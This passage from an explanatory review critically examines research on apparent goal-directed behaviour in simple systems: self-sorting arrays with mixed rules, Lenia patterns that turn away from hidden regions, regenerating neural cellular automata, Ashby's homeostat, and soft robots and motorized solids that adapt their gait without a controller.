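Because each cell has its own rule, an array can contain a mixture of rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned rules to cells at random and found that arrays with any combination of the three still sorted completely. They then measured *aggregation*, the share of cells whose neighbour follows the same rule. When two rules are equally common, aggregation is about 0.5 at both the start and the end, because the final order depends only on the numbers being sorted, which are unrelated to the rules.

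In between, it rose. No cell can detect which rule another cell follows, yet cells with the same rule gathered together:

| Mixture | Peak aggregation | Peak in control | Point in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 | 42% |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 | 21% |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 | 19% |

In the control, each cell had one of two labels, but all the cells followed the same rule. If the control figures are right, the clustering to explain is the gap between the two columns, which ranges from 0.04 to 0.12, not the larger distance from 0.5.

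However, the paper describes the control in two ways. The text gives the peaks above, while the caption of the matching figure reports no significant deviation from 0.5. Both could be true, because aggregation in an array of 100 cells fluctuates by chance, and a single run could easily peak at 0.6 even if the average over 100 runs stays flat. Comparing the control's peaks with those of the mixtures is fair only if Zhang and colleagues calculated both in the same way, and the paper doesn't make that clear.

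They attribute the clustering to a difference in speed. Selection sort needs 1,095.5 swaps on average, less than half as many as the other two. Cells that follow the faster rule reach their places first, so they end up near each other, and the slower cells later move in between them.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues assigned each number from 1 to 10 to ten cells. Cells with equal numbers can be in any order, so finishing the sort does not force clusters apart. Aggregation stayed high to the end in both mixtures that included selection sort, at 0.65 with bubble sort and 0.7 with insertion sort. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which need similar numbers of swaps, aggregation peaked 13% of the way through. They conclude that efficiency can explain the clustering.

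That seems plausible, although a similar total number of swaps doesn't mean that cells move at the same time. Bubble cells can start at once, while an insertion cell waits until everything to its left is in order. This might explain the brief clustering of those two. A more direct test would give all the cells the same rule but make half of them skip every second turn. If the fast and slow cells separated, a difference in speed alone would be enough to cause clustering.

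The paper goes further and describes clustering as an implicit goal, suggesting that such behaviour can "aim for a specific parameter value", such as an aggregation of 0.69. But an average can repeat from run to run without a target, just as repeated sets of fair coin tosses average 50% heads. Evidence of a target would have to come from perturbing the system. An experimenter could rearrange the cells midway through a run to push aggregation above 0.69 and see whether it came back down.

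Zhang and colleagues also mixed cells that sorted in opposite directions, and none of these arrays became fully sorted. Final sortedness was 73.73% when bubble cells sorted upwards and insertion cells downwards, and 42.5% and 38.31% in the other two combinations. Mixing directions therefore disrupts sorting much more than mixing methods does.

### Basal intelligence and feedback

Zhang and colleagues present all this as a minimal case of "basal intelligence". Following James, they define intelligence as some degree of competence in reaching goals despite barriers and unexpected challenges. A goal is a state that a system has some ability to reach despite a range of challenges, even if the system is not aware of it. By these definitions, an array that sorts itself with a broken cell has a small degree of intelligence.

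They write that "there is no magic here" and that everything that happens follows from the code. But they argue that knowing the code didn't lead anyone to predict the delayed gratification or the clustering, so researchers should test even simple systems for abilities instead of assuming that they have none. They add that underestimating a system's abilities also has downsides, such as missed opportunities in engineering and medicine.

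The advice to test is sound, and few people would have guessed the clustering from the rules. But the definition of a goal is broad enough to include the marble in its bowl. The ability to back away from the goal was supposed to set the arrays apart, and in bubble sort that ability disappears when progress is measured by counting inversions. The array is then an error-minimizing system, the kind that Zhang and colleagues contrast with it.

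They also write that the algorithms were "purely open-loop with no feedback", because the cells have no step that checks whether an action had the desired effect. They find the arrays' apparent goal-seeking more striking for this reason.

The cells use feedback constantly, but only locally. Each cell compares its number with its neighbours' current numbers before it swaps, so each swap depends on earlier ones, as in ordinary bubble sort. No cell monitors the order of the whole array. An unaffiliated web visualization of the study, also titled *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, shows these local comparisons in its pseudo-code, where each cell's first two steps are to look left and look right.

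The cells depend on feedback to sort the array. Swapping positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3 again sorts 3 4 1 2. An open-loop system would make those same swaps whatever the order of the numbers. It would turn the sorted array 1 2 3 4 into 3 4 1 2, whereas the real cells would leave it unchanged.

### Whether it is still the same algorithm

The study is appealing partly because its subject is familiar, as students have worked through these algorithms for decades. In *Ep 259* of his podcast ToKCast, Hall (2026) disputes the claim that they contain surprising behaviour that nobody had bothered to look for. The episode's title includes the phrase "Bait and Switch". In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a listener, vladiim, sets out the objection, prompted by the episode, that once each element acts on its own local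 rule, the researcher is studying a system of interacting agents rather than the original algorithm. On this view, it is no surprise that agents with different strategies separate, because researchers have known since Conway's Game of Life in 1970 that such systems produce complex patterns from simple rules.

*Analog computation with transcriptional networks* (2025) draws a similar distinction for a different system, a set of equations in which neighbouring values trade places continuously and simultaneously. It calls the result "not exactly an implementation of bubble sort" because the swaps don't happen one after another.

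Zhang and colleagues state that they replaced the central controller with local rules, and they ran the traditional versions for comparison. But they still describe their result as the discovery of problem-solving in "simple, familiar algorithms", the description at issue in the objection.

The objection is stronger for some algorithms and results than for others. Cell-view bubble sort makes the same kind and number of swaps as the traditional version, mainly in a different order. Cell-view selection sort needs 11 times as many swaps as the traditional version, so it is hard to call it the same algorithm. Delayed gratification also appears in the traditional versions, so the change of algorithm can't be its cause. Clustering, however, is a property of the new system rather than a hidden property of the textbook algorithms, because a single controller running a single algorithm has no mixture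 of rules to separate.

Hall's objection also leaves open whether the new system is robust. That depends more on the details of the program than on its name, and the informal follow-ups don't settle those details. *Truth Bubbles*, an analysis of a variant of radix sort, reports high delayed gratification both with and without frozen cells, which suggests that the measure doesn't depend on obstacles there either.

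*Context Completes the Rule* (2025), a notebook meant to replicate the study with 20 cells, measures neither delayed gratification nor clustering. In one of its tests, each comparison has a 15% chance of being skipped. The array still sorts, but a skipped swap only delays sorting and never adds an inversion. In another test, some positions sort backwards and others swap at random. The notebook describes this array as converging too, but its code would keep disturbing the array even after it was sorted. The code also ties each rule to a position instead of letting it move with the cell, so it couldn't have reproduced the clustering that Zhang and colleagues observed.

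## Simulated patterns that avoid obstacles and regrow after damage

A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells that stay in place while their numbers change, unlike the cells in the sorting arrays, which moved but kept their numbers. At each step, the same rule gives every cell a new value based only on the cells near it. Anything that appears to travel across the grid is a pattern made up of different cells from one moment to the next, as a moving wave is made up of different water.

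The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, where a cell is either on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Five cells in the right arrangement form a *glider*, which returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. The rule doesn't specify gliders, and people discovered them by running it.

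In 2014 the cognitive scientist Randall Beer classified all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) perturbations that a glider can receive from its immediate surroundings, to find out which ones it can survive. Such studies suggest that gliders are usually fragile, according to Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*. Some patterns in Lenia, a newer cellular automaton, withstand perturbations much better.

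### Lenia's update rule

Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced Lenia in 2019 as a continuous relative of the Game of Life. A cell can have any value from 0 to 1, and the grid wraps round at its edges. The rule first takes a weighted average, U, of the values in a disc around the cell. The weights, known as the *kernel*, depend only on distance and add up to 1. A growth function, G, then turns this average into a number between −1 and 1, and the cell adds a small fraction, Δt, of that number to its value:

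new value = clip(old value + Δt × G(U))

Clipping means that a result below 0 becomes 0 and a result above 1 becomes 1. A typical growth function is a bell curve:

G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

Growth is fastest when the average equals μ, and it turns negative when the average is too far from μ in either direction. With μ = 0.15 and σ = 0.015, for example, a cell grows only if the average around it lies between about 0.132 and 0.168, and shrinks if its neighbourhood is emptier or more crowded. Empty space stays empty, because an average of 0 gives a growth of −1 and clipping holds the cell at 0.

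Most combinations of rule and starting shape produce patterns that either fade to nothing or spread without limit. In a few, growth and decline balance, so a compact pattern persists. Some of these patterns travel by growing new cells at the front while the cells at the back die.

### Patterns that turn away from hidden regions

In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Jesse Cool, Michael Levin and two colleagues tested four travelling patterns from Chan's catalogue: O2u (also called the Orbium), K4s, K6s and S1s. Levin also co-authored the sorting study. Each pattern runs under its own version of the rule. The obstacles were hidden regions, whose cells the experimenters left out of every average. They built ten environments with hidden regions of different sizes and shapes. In each environment, they started each pattern in the centre facing each of 360 directions and ran it for 2,000 steps,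 for a total of 3,600 runs per pattern.

Three of the four tended to turn away, and S1s died when it met a hidden region. The experimenters named the behaviour *agnosiophobia*, fear of the unknown. They also placed a small hidden patch, 3 × 3 cells, on each active cell of each pattern in turn, left it there, and recorded what happened:

| Pattern | At a hidden region | With a small hidden patch on its body |
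| --- | --- | --- |
| O2u | Curves away, more strongly as it gets nearer | Dies if the patch is at the centre of the leading edge or in parts of the core; patches just ahead of these places can turn it by almost 180° |
| K4s | Follows the edge, or collapses into a pulsing shape and re-emerges in the opposite direction | Dies in a few places, which lie behind zones that cause large turns |
| K6s | Often follows the edge | Never dies, though some patches along its axis make it explode or change form; turns weakly |
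| S1s | Dies | Dies along most of its front |

O2u survived longest on average, followed by K6s, K4s and S1s.

To decide whether a pattern had recovered, Cool and colleagues listed the values of its active cells from largest to smallest and compared this list with a standard one. They counted the pattern as recovered if the difference between the lists, averaged over five steps, was smaller than the largest difference seen in undisturbed runs, and as dead if its values added up to less than 0.01. The list does not depend on the pattern's position, its orientation or how its values are arranged. A scrambled copy would therefore pass, but the researchers report that the test reliably separates intact patterns from empty grids, explosions and changed forms.

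In all four patterns, a small patch on either flank generally caused a turn to the opposite side. This largely rules out the possibility that the tracks give a false impression of avoidance. If patterns turned at random near a hidden region, those that turned towards it would soon die, and the long tracks would mostly belong to those that had turned away. But with random turning, the survivors of the small patches would have gone both ways.

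The experimenters chose patterns that were stable and moved. This selected to some extent for keeping a shape, but not for keeping it near a hidden region, so this ability is close to "not designed in" in the strict sense.

### A heading that nothing restores

Cool and colleagues' explanation depends on a difference between these patterns and the marble in its bowl. The bowl has a single lowest point. Suppose the marble lies instead in a ring-shaped groove, like the bottom of a ring cake tin. After a flick, the walls bring it back to the bottom of the groove, but it can settle at a different place on the ring, because the whole ring is the attractor.

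A Lenia pattern can likewise take any heading. The rule treats all directions alike, so an O2u travelling north is as stable as one travelling west. When a hidden region distorts the pattern, the dynamics restore its shape, but it continues in whatever direction it is then moving. Cool and colleagues call this *partial equifinality*, because different disturbances lead back to the same shape but to different headings.

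A pattern with a free heading can avoid an obstacle only if the disturbance changes its heading before killing it. In O2u and K4s, the zones where a patch causes large turns lie in front of the lethal zones, so a hidden region in the pattern's path affects the turning zones first. S1s also has a free heading, but its lethal zone is its leading edge, leaving it no time to turn.

The patches that turned a pattern most also came close to destroying it. Every large change of heading followed a long recovery from severe distortion, although many such recoveries hardly changed the heading. By contrast, a gentle push along the ring moves the marble in the groove a long way without lifting it up the wall, so a free direction alone can't explain why large turns happened only after severe distortion.

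Cool and colleagues suggest that patterns turn when a disturbance leaves them near the edge of their basin of attraction. There, small differences between states decide whether the pattern recovers, dies or changes form, and a pattern that only just recovers may face another way. K6s fits this account, since no patch of this size killed it and it turned only weakly. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers infer that the states leading to turning and death are close together from the fact that the turning and lethal zones are adjacent on the pattern's body. They did not map the edge of the basin, which is hard to compute, and they say it is not yet known why some rules link disturbance to heading and others don't.

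The turn involves a simple feedback loop. As O2u rotates away, less of the hidden region lies within reach of its cells, so the disturbance weakens. An experimenter could break this loop by moving a hidden patch along with the pattern, at a fixed distance from its right flank. If the account above is right, O2u would keep turning left and travel in a circle.

Turning away also differs from going round an obstacle. Romeo goes round the wall and still reaches Juliet, but O2u has no destination, and nothing returns it to its old course. Only its shape stays the same. Cool and colleagues suggest that preserving this shape may be its goal, although Lenia has no energy variable and so falls outside Heylighen's definition.

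### Why the turn leads away from the hidden region

The rule treats left and right alike, so if a pattern is its own mirror image, a hidden region on its right must have the opposite effect to one on its left. This symmetry doesn't determine whether the pattern turns away from hidden regions or steers into them. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the turn "could have been otherwise".

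The direction depends on how a hidden region affects the average. The experimenters did not simply count hidden cells as zeros. They added up the visible cells and divided by the share of the kernel that falls on them:

U = (weighted sum of visible cells) / (total weight of visible cells)

Suppose 20% of a cell's kernel falls on a hidden region that is empty, and the ordinary rule would give the cell an average of 0.12. The new rule gives 0.12/0.8 = 0.15. With the growth function above, the cell's growth rises from −0.73 to 1, the maximum. A nearby cell with an ordinary average of 0.15 goes to about 0.19, and its growth drops from 1 to −0.91, so the same hidden region makes the first cell grow and the second shrink. The direction in which the whole pattern turns depends on how many cells of each kind it has and where they are, so different patterns may turn different ways.

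All four patterns turned away from patches on their flanks. If each pattern were equally likely to turn toward a patch or away from it, all four would turn away one time in 16, so four patterns are too few to show whether Lenia generally favours avoidance.

The experimenters chose the formula. In effect, it fills the hidden region with the average of whatever is visible, so an empty region beside a pattern acts as though part of the pattern extended into it. If hidden cells counted as zeros instead, an empty hidden region would have the same effect as ordinary empty space, and O2u would keep going straight until its front cells entered the region. The patterns turn at a distance because of the division in the formula, so "fear of the unknown" overstates what they are doing.

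Cool and colleagues defend the division as a minimal intervention because it gives the remaining information more weight and keeps hidden cells from adding false zeros. The choice is reasonable, but they tested no other type of disturbance. The obvious next experiment is to repeat the runs with hidden cells counted as zeros, or fixed at some other value, and see which of the turns remain.

The type of obstacle matters a lot. In another experiment, Hamon and colleagues added solid obstacles to Lenia, which make growth so negative that no active cell can survive where they lie. The obstacles don't directly affect cells elsewhere, so a pattern can't respond to one until the two touch. The Orbium, which was the best of the four at avoiding hidden regions, dies when it runs into these obstacles.

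### Patterns from a search with obstacles

Hamon and colleagues searched for patterns that could survive such collisions. Their search adjusted the 130 numbers that define a Lenia rule, along with a starting square of 40 × 40 cells. It repeatedly picked a target position on the grid, took the earlier result that had come closest to that position, and improved that result by *gradient descent*, which changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error was the difference, after 50 steps, between the grid and a small disc at the target. The first targets were close to the start, and later ones were further away, in a half of the grid where the search placed eight round obstacles at random for each run.

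The search therefore rewarded patterns for getting through obstacles. The researchers then tested each moving pattern 50 times, for 2,000 steps each time, among 24 obstacles, one of them directly in its path. A pattern survived a run if it was still a single compact mass at the end, and they called it robust if it survived at least 95% of its runs.

Ten searches produced 1,600 sets of parameters, of which 486 gave moving patterns and 261 gave robust ones. For comparison, the researchers used the same amount of computing to try 117,000 random sets, which gave 30 moving patterns, 20 of them robust.

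The search was much better at finding patterns that move. But the random patterns are a useful baseline because nobody had trained them, and 67% of those that moved were robust, compared with 54% of the moving patterns from the search. Surviving fixed obstacles seems fairly common among Lenia patterns that can travel. Slow patterns may also pass the test more easily, since a pattern that gets stuck against an obstacle still passes if it stays whole.

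The ten searches also differed widely in how many of the 261 robust patterns they produced. According to the preprint of the same title (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024), two searches produced 183 of them, while six produced only 14 between them, and one of those six produced none. Each search builds on its own earlier results, so its patterns are closely related and the 261 should not be counted as independent successes.

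The advantages of the search show up in harder tests. Hamon and colleagues took the ten best patterns from the search, from the random trials and from the original Lenia papers, whose patterns came from random trials, mutation and editing by hand. "Best" meant fastest among obstacles while still passing the basic test. They then applied disturbances that the search had not included. These are some of the average survival rates:

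| Disturbance | Search with obstacles | Random trials | Original Lenia papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48 fixed obstacles | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Obstacles moving 1 cell per step | 97% | 42% | 2% |
| Obstacles moving 2 cells per step | 71% | 13% | 0% |
| Obstacles moving 3 cells per step | 32% | 7% | 0% |
| Each cell has a 20% chance of updating at each step | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Heavy noise in the starting square | 94% | 79% | 32% |
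| Pattern shrunk to 15% of its size | 90% | 30% | 0% |
| Strong noise in every update | 3% | 18% | 56% |

With fixed obstacles, the three groups perform almost equally well, partly because all the patterns had already passed a similar test. With moving obstacles, the patterns from the search do far better than the other two groups. They also move much faster among obstacles, at 1.94 cells per step, compared with 0.53 for the random patterns and 0.34 for those from the Lenia papers.

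Adding noise to every update reverses the ranking. The same step size scales both noise and growth, so patterns whose rules change cells slowly also receive less noise, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, training against obstacles evidently did not make the patterns robust to every kind of disturbance.

Hamon and colleagues also repeated the search without obstacles. The new patterns were faster on an empty grid but much less robust to obstacles, especially moving ones. They were less robust even than patterns of the same speed from the original search. So training on fixed obstacles caused much of the robustness to moving ones, and only the extension from fixed to moving obstacles was not designed in.

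Some results were less related to the training. The search ran one pattern at a time, but when the researchers put several copies on one grid, some kept their separate shapes after colliding, and some collisions produced a third pattern. The researchers suspect that, by penalizing excess growth, the search produced a rule that also suppresses a neighbour's cells. The starting shape could also vary, but a large disc broke up into several patterns, and a small one, or one without a lopsided gradient of values, often died out.

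They then erased part of a pattern by hand, with no obstacle nearby, and the pattern changed direction as it regrew the missing part. This supports the idea that turning is a by-product of repair, as it appears to be in O2u. The result is an observation from films, not a measured rate. The damage also wasn't entirely new, because obstacles in the training had destroyed cells on contact.

### Regrowth before and after training on damage

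Regrowth had already attracted attention in a different kind of automaton. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the handwritten rule with a small neural network. Each cell holds 16 numbers, including three for its visible colour and one that marks whether it is alive. Every cell uses the same network to update its numbers from those of its neighbours. Training adjusts the network until a single seed cell grows into a chosen picture, such as a butterfly.

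They trained these models in three ways, and the amount of regrowth differed:

- *Growing* models learned only to produce the picture from a seed. What happened afterwards did not affect their score. Some pictures later exploded and some decayed, but some were almost stable, and a few models could even regrow missing parts.
- *Persistent* models also learned to keep the picture in place for a long time. They often developed some ability to regrow, although the training included no deliberate damage.
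- *Regenerating* models had parts of their pictures erased during training. Their regrowth was much stronger, especially after damage to the centre.

Some regrowth occurred before anyone trained for it, but it was partial and unreliable. As with the headless frog, "often" and "some" are too vague to give a rate.

When the growing models repair damage, they show robustness in the weaker sense, since training rewarded them for producing the picture, not for repairing it. One possible reason they can repair it is that a damaged picture can resemble a half-grown one, which the network has learned to complete.

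The persistent models are a less clear case because of how they learn to persist. Training keeps a pool of pictures from earlier runs and often starts from one of these instead of a seed. These pictures contain the model's own errors, so training rewards the model for correcting them. A hole is a much larger error than a few wrong colours, but learning to correct small errors may widen the finished picture's basin of attraction enough to include some large ones. If so, the persistent models had already encountered similar disturbances in training, although nobody had introduced them on purpose.

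Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that Mordvintsev did not deliberately breed his virtual butterflies to regrow lost parts and that the regrowth happened spontaneously. This account fits the growing and persistent models, but not the regenerating ones, which regrow best.

In more recent work, models that had learned several patterns did not spontaneously regrow the right one after damage. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes models trained to produce textures, which are repeating surface patterns. A model trained on a single texture, using a pool but no damage, can repair itself. A model trained the same way on several textures fills the damaged area with patches of different ones. Erasing an area probably erases the information about which texture belongs there, and with several attractors available, the cells can settle into the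 wrong one. The researchers had to add damage to the training to get the right texture back.

Many newer studies plan for damage from the start. In every round of training, *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) erases random circles from some of the pictures and replaces the worst picture with a fresh seed, so that the model is trained on both repair and growth. The resulting pattern of about 500 living cells repairs local damage within about 45 steps. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review, tests regrowth after cells are removed as a standard measure for comparing designs.

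A model trained on some kinds of damage can also repair others. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), the cells of a three-dimensional shape learned to predict the direction in which a piece was missing. They were trained on shapes with spherical or cubic holes, and their predictions were more than 90% accurate for every type of shape tested. The researchers then used the predictions to rebuild shapes from only a few cells, which had never been a starting point in training. The model recovered almost all of the shapes, which was more than the researchers expected. The rebuilding uses the same skill the cells learned in training. Each cell predicts the direction of what is missing, and as the shape fills in, it becomes more like the shapes used in training.

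## Machines that adapt their movement without a controller

A Lenia pattern that survives a hidden region keeps whatever heading it has afterward. Ashby's *homeostat*, an electrical machine from 1948, instead continues to change after a disturbance until it finds an arrangement that works. The machine stays in place, and little of it moves except four magnets. More recent machines walk, swim and crawl, also without a central controller that chooses their movements.

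### The homeostat's two loops

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. According to *Design for a Brain*, each unit sends out a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre. The current goes to the other three units, where it helps to turn their magnets. Every connection has a strength and a sign, and the sign determines which way the current pushes the magnet.

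These connections form a fast feedback loop, in which the magnets' movements change the currents and the currents move the magnets. The simplest case is a single unit that feeds its current back to itself. If there is enough drag on the magnet, its deviation x roughly follows

dx/dt = ax

where a stands for the connection's sign and strength. If a is negative, the deviation shrinks, and the magnet returns to the centre whenever somebody pushes it. If a is positive, the magnet runs away from the centre faster and faster.

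A slower loop changes the sign and strength of each connection. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and a switch starts stepping through its positions. Each position gives the connection a different sign and strength, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until a setting brings the magnet back within the limit. Four switches with 25 positions each provide 390,625 combinations. Ashby called a system with this second loop *ultrastable*.

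In one test, the operator reversed the wiring of a single unit, so that the setting that had steadied the magnet now drove it away. The first new setting worked. When the operator reversed the wiring again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. If half the settings suit each direction of wiring, the search should take two tries on average, and four or more one time in eight, so both results are consistent with chance. The second reversal restored the original wiring, but the machine had no memory of the setting that had worked at the start and had to search again.

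With two units, a deviation travels from one magnet to the other and back. The returning effect reduces the deviation if the two connections have opposite signs and increases it if they have the same sign. When the operator reversed one connection, the switch kept stepping until it had reversed the other. The machine had compensated for exactly the change the operator made, although no part of it had identified that change.

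### What Ashby built in

Ashby designed the homeostat's search, the limits that start it and the rule that ends it, but he did not choose the settings it finds. The individual trials are random, but keeping the successful one is not, because Ashby designed the machine to do that. The British Library's (2016) description of the homeostat as showing how something that only seems purposeful can come about by randomness therefore applies only to the trials.

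The design also anticipated the reversed connections, since the operator made them with the machine's own controls. A better test came from complications that Ashby thought of only after he had built the machine. In one, he tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre so that they moved together. This made a stable arrangement of three units unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached new settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, so each group of settings worked under only one of the two conditions.

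Even the homeostat's response to the fibre was designed in, in the strict sense, because the relay responds to anything that drives a magnet past the limit. It was undesigned in a weaker sense, since Ashby specified the outcome and a search found the settings that produced it. The homeostat can cope with a change that its current settings can't handle because it searches during the test, whereas a trained network's search has usually ended before the test begins.

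Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable one would make the roll worse only until it passed a set limit, then try other connections. A magnet in the homeostat can swing past 45° repeatedly without harm, but a plane may crash after a few bad settings. Ashby accepted a version of this point when he applied the idea to animals, since he required the limits that trigger a change to lie well inside the limits of survival.

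The search also becomes slow in large systems. Ashby estimated that an ordinary system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs a designer to specify only about six things and finds the rest by trial. If stability required the right one of two settings in each of 20 units, and every failure reset all of them, the search would take about a million tries on average. Battle, in *Ashby’s mobile homeostat*, put a simulated homeostat inside a simulated robot and found that the search took longer with more units. If no available combination is stable, the switches keep stepping.

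### Limbs that fall into step

*Physical synchronization of soft self-oscillating limbs for fast and autonomous locomotion* (Comoretto, Schomaker and Overvelde, 2024; published in Science in 2025) describes robots that, unlike the homeostat, have no part dedicated to changing their behaviour. Each limb is a soft silicone tube, bent double and held at both ends. A steady stream of air makes it flap like the inflatable dancing figures outside car dealerships.

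The flapping comes from kinks in the tube. A single sharp kink restricts the air, so pressure builds up behind it and pushes the kink along the tube. A new kink then forms upstream. Both kinks are gentler than the single one was, so air escapes more easily and the pressure drops. The falling pressure sharpens one kink until the other disappears, and the cycle starts again. The tip of the tube traces a loop, pushing against the ground on one side and swinging clear on the other, so each limb takes steps even though its air supply is constant.

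Limbs also have to step at suitable times relative to each other. Comoretto and colleagues first coordinated them inside the body, by connecting two limbs to the same air supply. The limbs moved together when the connecting tubes were shorter than 12 cm, alternated when the tubes were longer, and kept switching between the two patterns at 12 cm. A robot with four limbs and very short connecting channels synchronised its limbs within about 0.2 seconds and ran at 30 ± 2.5 body lengths per second, or 1.1 metres per second. It needed an air hose that delivered about 85 watts, and the researchers timed it on a flat surface.

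The adaptive behaviour belongs to a different and much slower robot. It weighs 76.7 grams and carries a battery and two limbs, each with its own pump, so no air passes between them. It hops about twice a second and covers 1.93 ± 0.07 body lengths, or 18.1 cm, per second. Any coordination between its limbs has to pass through the body and whatever the body touches, and Comoretto and colleagues tested this by changing the surroundings:

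| Condition | What the two limbs do |
| --- | --- |
| Upside down, touching nothing | Run at their own rates, out of step |
| On a flat floor or gravel | Step together |
| In water, free to sway | Alternate, 181 ± 8° apart |
| In water, prevented from swaying | Lose their synchrony |

On the ground, when one limb pushes off, it tends to make the other push off too. In water, the robot sways from side to side, and each limb's stroke seems to suppress the other's.

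A textbook model of two coupled oscillators shows how such a change can alter the gait. Write φ for how far one limb is ahead of the other in its cycle, d for the difference between their natural rates, and K for the strength of the coupling:

dφ/dt = d − K sin φ

Without coupling, K is zero and the limbs' phases drift apart. If K is positive and larger than the difference in rates, φ settles near 0° and the limbs step together. If K is negative and strong enough, φ settles near 180° and they alternate. For limbs with equal natural rates, −K cos φ is a Lyapunov function. Its minimum is at 0° on the ground and moves to 180° when K changes sign. On this account, entering the water moves the attractor and the limbs follow within seconds, without the robot choosing a swimming gait.

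Comoretto and colleagues did not fit this equation to their robot, but their experiments support the general explanation. The limbs lost their synchrony when the robot was turned over and when it was held still in water, both of which interrupt the coupling. The information that keeps the limbs in step therefore passes through the floor or the swaying body.

The builders set out to make the limbs synchronize, and they fitted the robot with air-filled pouches so that it would float. But they included no component to make the limbs alternate in water, so the change of gait is much closer to "not designed in" than the hopping is. The main article reports the phase of the swimming gait but no swimming speed, so it doesn't show how well the new gait works.

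### Escaping from a U-shaped obstacle

When the robot bumps into something, the contact briefly puts its limbs out of step, and the robot turns on the spot. In one demonstration, it escaped from a U-shaped obstacle after a series of turns that Comoretto and colleagues describe as noisy and random.

This resembles the homeostat's search, although nobody built a relay to start it. When the robot hits a wall, it changes direction, largely at random, and it keeps doing so until it is clear of the wall. As in the homeostat, the results of earlier attempts do not guide later ones.

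As with James's bubbles in stirred water, chance alone might be enough for the robot to escape a U-shaped trap, so the fair null model is a robot that turns by random amounts at random times. The real robot should do better because it turns only when something is in the way. Measuring this advantage would require timing repeated escapes, since a single success shows only that escape is possible.

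### Solids made of motorized links

Jonas Veenstra, Corentin Coulais and colleagues described in Nature in 2025 a chain, a wheel and a ball built from identical motorized units joined by elastic springs. The University of Amsterdam's *odd objects that adapt and move without a brain* (2025) reports that the chain wriggles through a winding tunnel, the wheel rolls uphill and over bumps, and the ball, a flat hexagonal grid of units, rolls on level ground but switches to crawling on a slope.

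The units interact in a *non-reciprocal* way, which means that one unit reacts to its neighbour differently from how the neighbour reacts to it. Al-Izzi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonreciprocal buckling makes active filaments polyfunctional*, a later paper from the same laboratory, give the rule for a chain. Each motor twists its hinge in proportion to the bend of the next hinge minus the bend of the previous one:

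torque on hinge i = k(bend of hinge i+1 − bend of hinge i−1)

For two neighbouring hinges with bends θ₁ and θ₂, this gives a torque of kθ₂ on the first and −kθ₁ on the second. These torques push the first hinge to bend in the same direction as the second, and the second to bend in the opposite direction to the first.

This lets the motors add energy whenever the shape goes through a cycle in the right order. Suppose the second hinge bends by an angle a, the first bends by a, the second straightens, and then the first straightens. The motors do no work in the first and last steps, because the hinge that controls the moving one is straight. In the second step, the torque on the first hinge is ka, so its motor does work of ka². In the third, the torque on the second hinge is −ka, which helps it straighten and adds another ka². The chain is then back in its original shape, and the motors have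 supplied 2ka². If the steps happened in the opposite order, the motors would absorb the same amount. Ordinary springs would give back exactly the energy they took in. According to Quanta Magazine, this surplus is why such a wheel can travel uphill.

Energy served as the Lyapunov function for the marble, but it can't here because the motors keep supplying it. The system can settle into a repeating cycle of shapes instead of coming to rest. When Al-Izzi and colleagues squeezed a short chain between two clamps, it leaned to one side at first, then snapped back and forth continuously once they had made k large enough compared with the stiffness of the hinges. They repeatedly disturbed a version with only two free hinge angles, and each time it returned to the same rhythm and amplitude. When they removed the squeeze from a longer chain, the snapping stopped, so the cycle depends on the confinement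 as well as the motors.

For the wheel, gravity and the ground supply the load. Gravity presses the wheel down, and the motors make it stretch diagonally instead of just flattening. This tips it forward, gravity deforms it again in its new position, and the process repeats. A bump also deforms the wheel, and the units respond by the same rule. A slope presumably changes the ball's gait similarly, by changing how its weight loads the units. Vincenzo Vitelli, one of the physicists, says that such a machine "gains more energy the more obstacles it encounters". That is possible if the obstacles cause larger cycles of deformation, since the work grows with the square of the bend, but larger movements also lose more energy to friction.

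The builders intended these objects to cross rough ground, but they do not seem to have planned for damage. According to the University of Chicago's *Scientists create ‘odd’ objects that adapt and move over obstacles*, an object kept moving after the researchers switched off more than half of its units, and Colin Scheibner, another of the physicists, recalls "a sense of shock" at how robust the objects were. Since every unit follows the same rule and no unit controls the others, losing one removes only a share of the driving force.

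The pattern of the damage probably matters as well as the amount. *More is less in unpercolated active solids* (2025) finds that, in lattices of similar units, the unusual response to shearing depends on clusters of active units that extend across the lattice. Without such clusters, making each unit more strongly non-reciprocal can weaken the lattice's overall response. These results are about shearing, not locomotion, but they suggest that a continuous band of dead units could do more harm than the same number scattered. Both universities' accounts are press releases that present the successes, and neither mentions which units were off or how much the object slowed down.

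### Whether the ground replaces sensing and planning

These solids use sensing, since each motor responds to the bends of neighbouring hinges, and the University of Amsterdam credits their reliability partly to sensing. "Without a brain" means that no central processor gathers the measurements and plans a movement. The hopping robot is a clearer example of contact replacing sensors, because its limbs have none.

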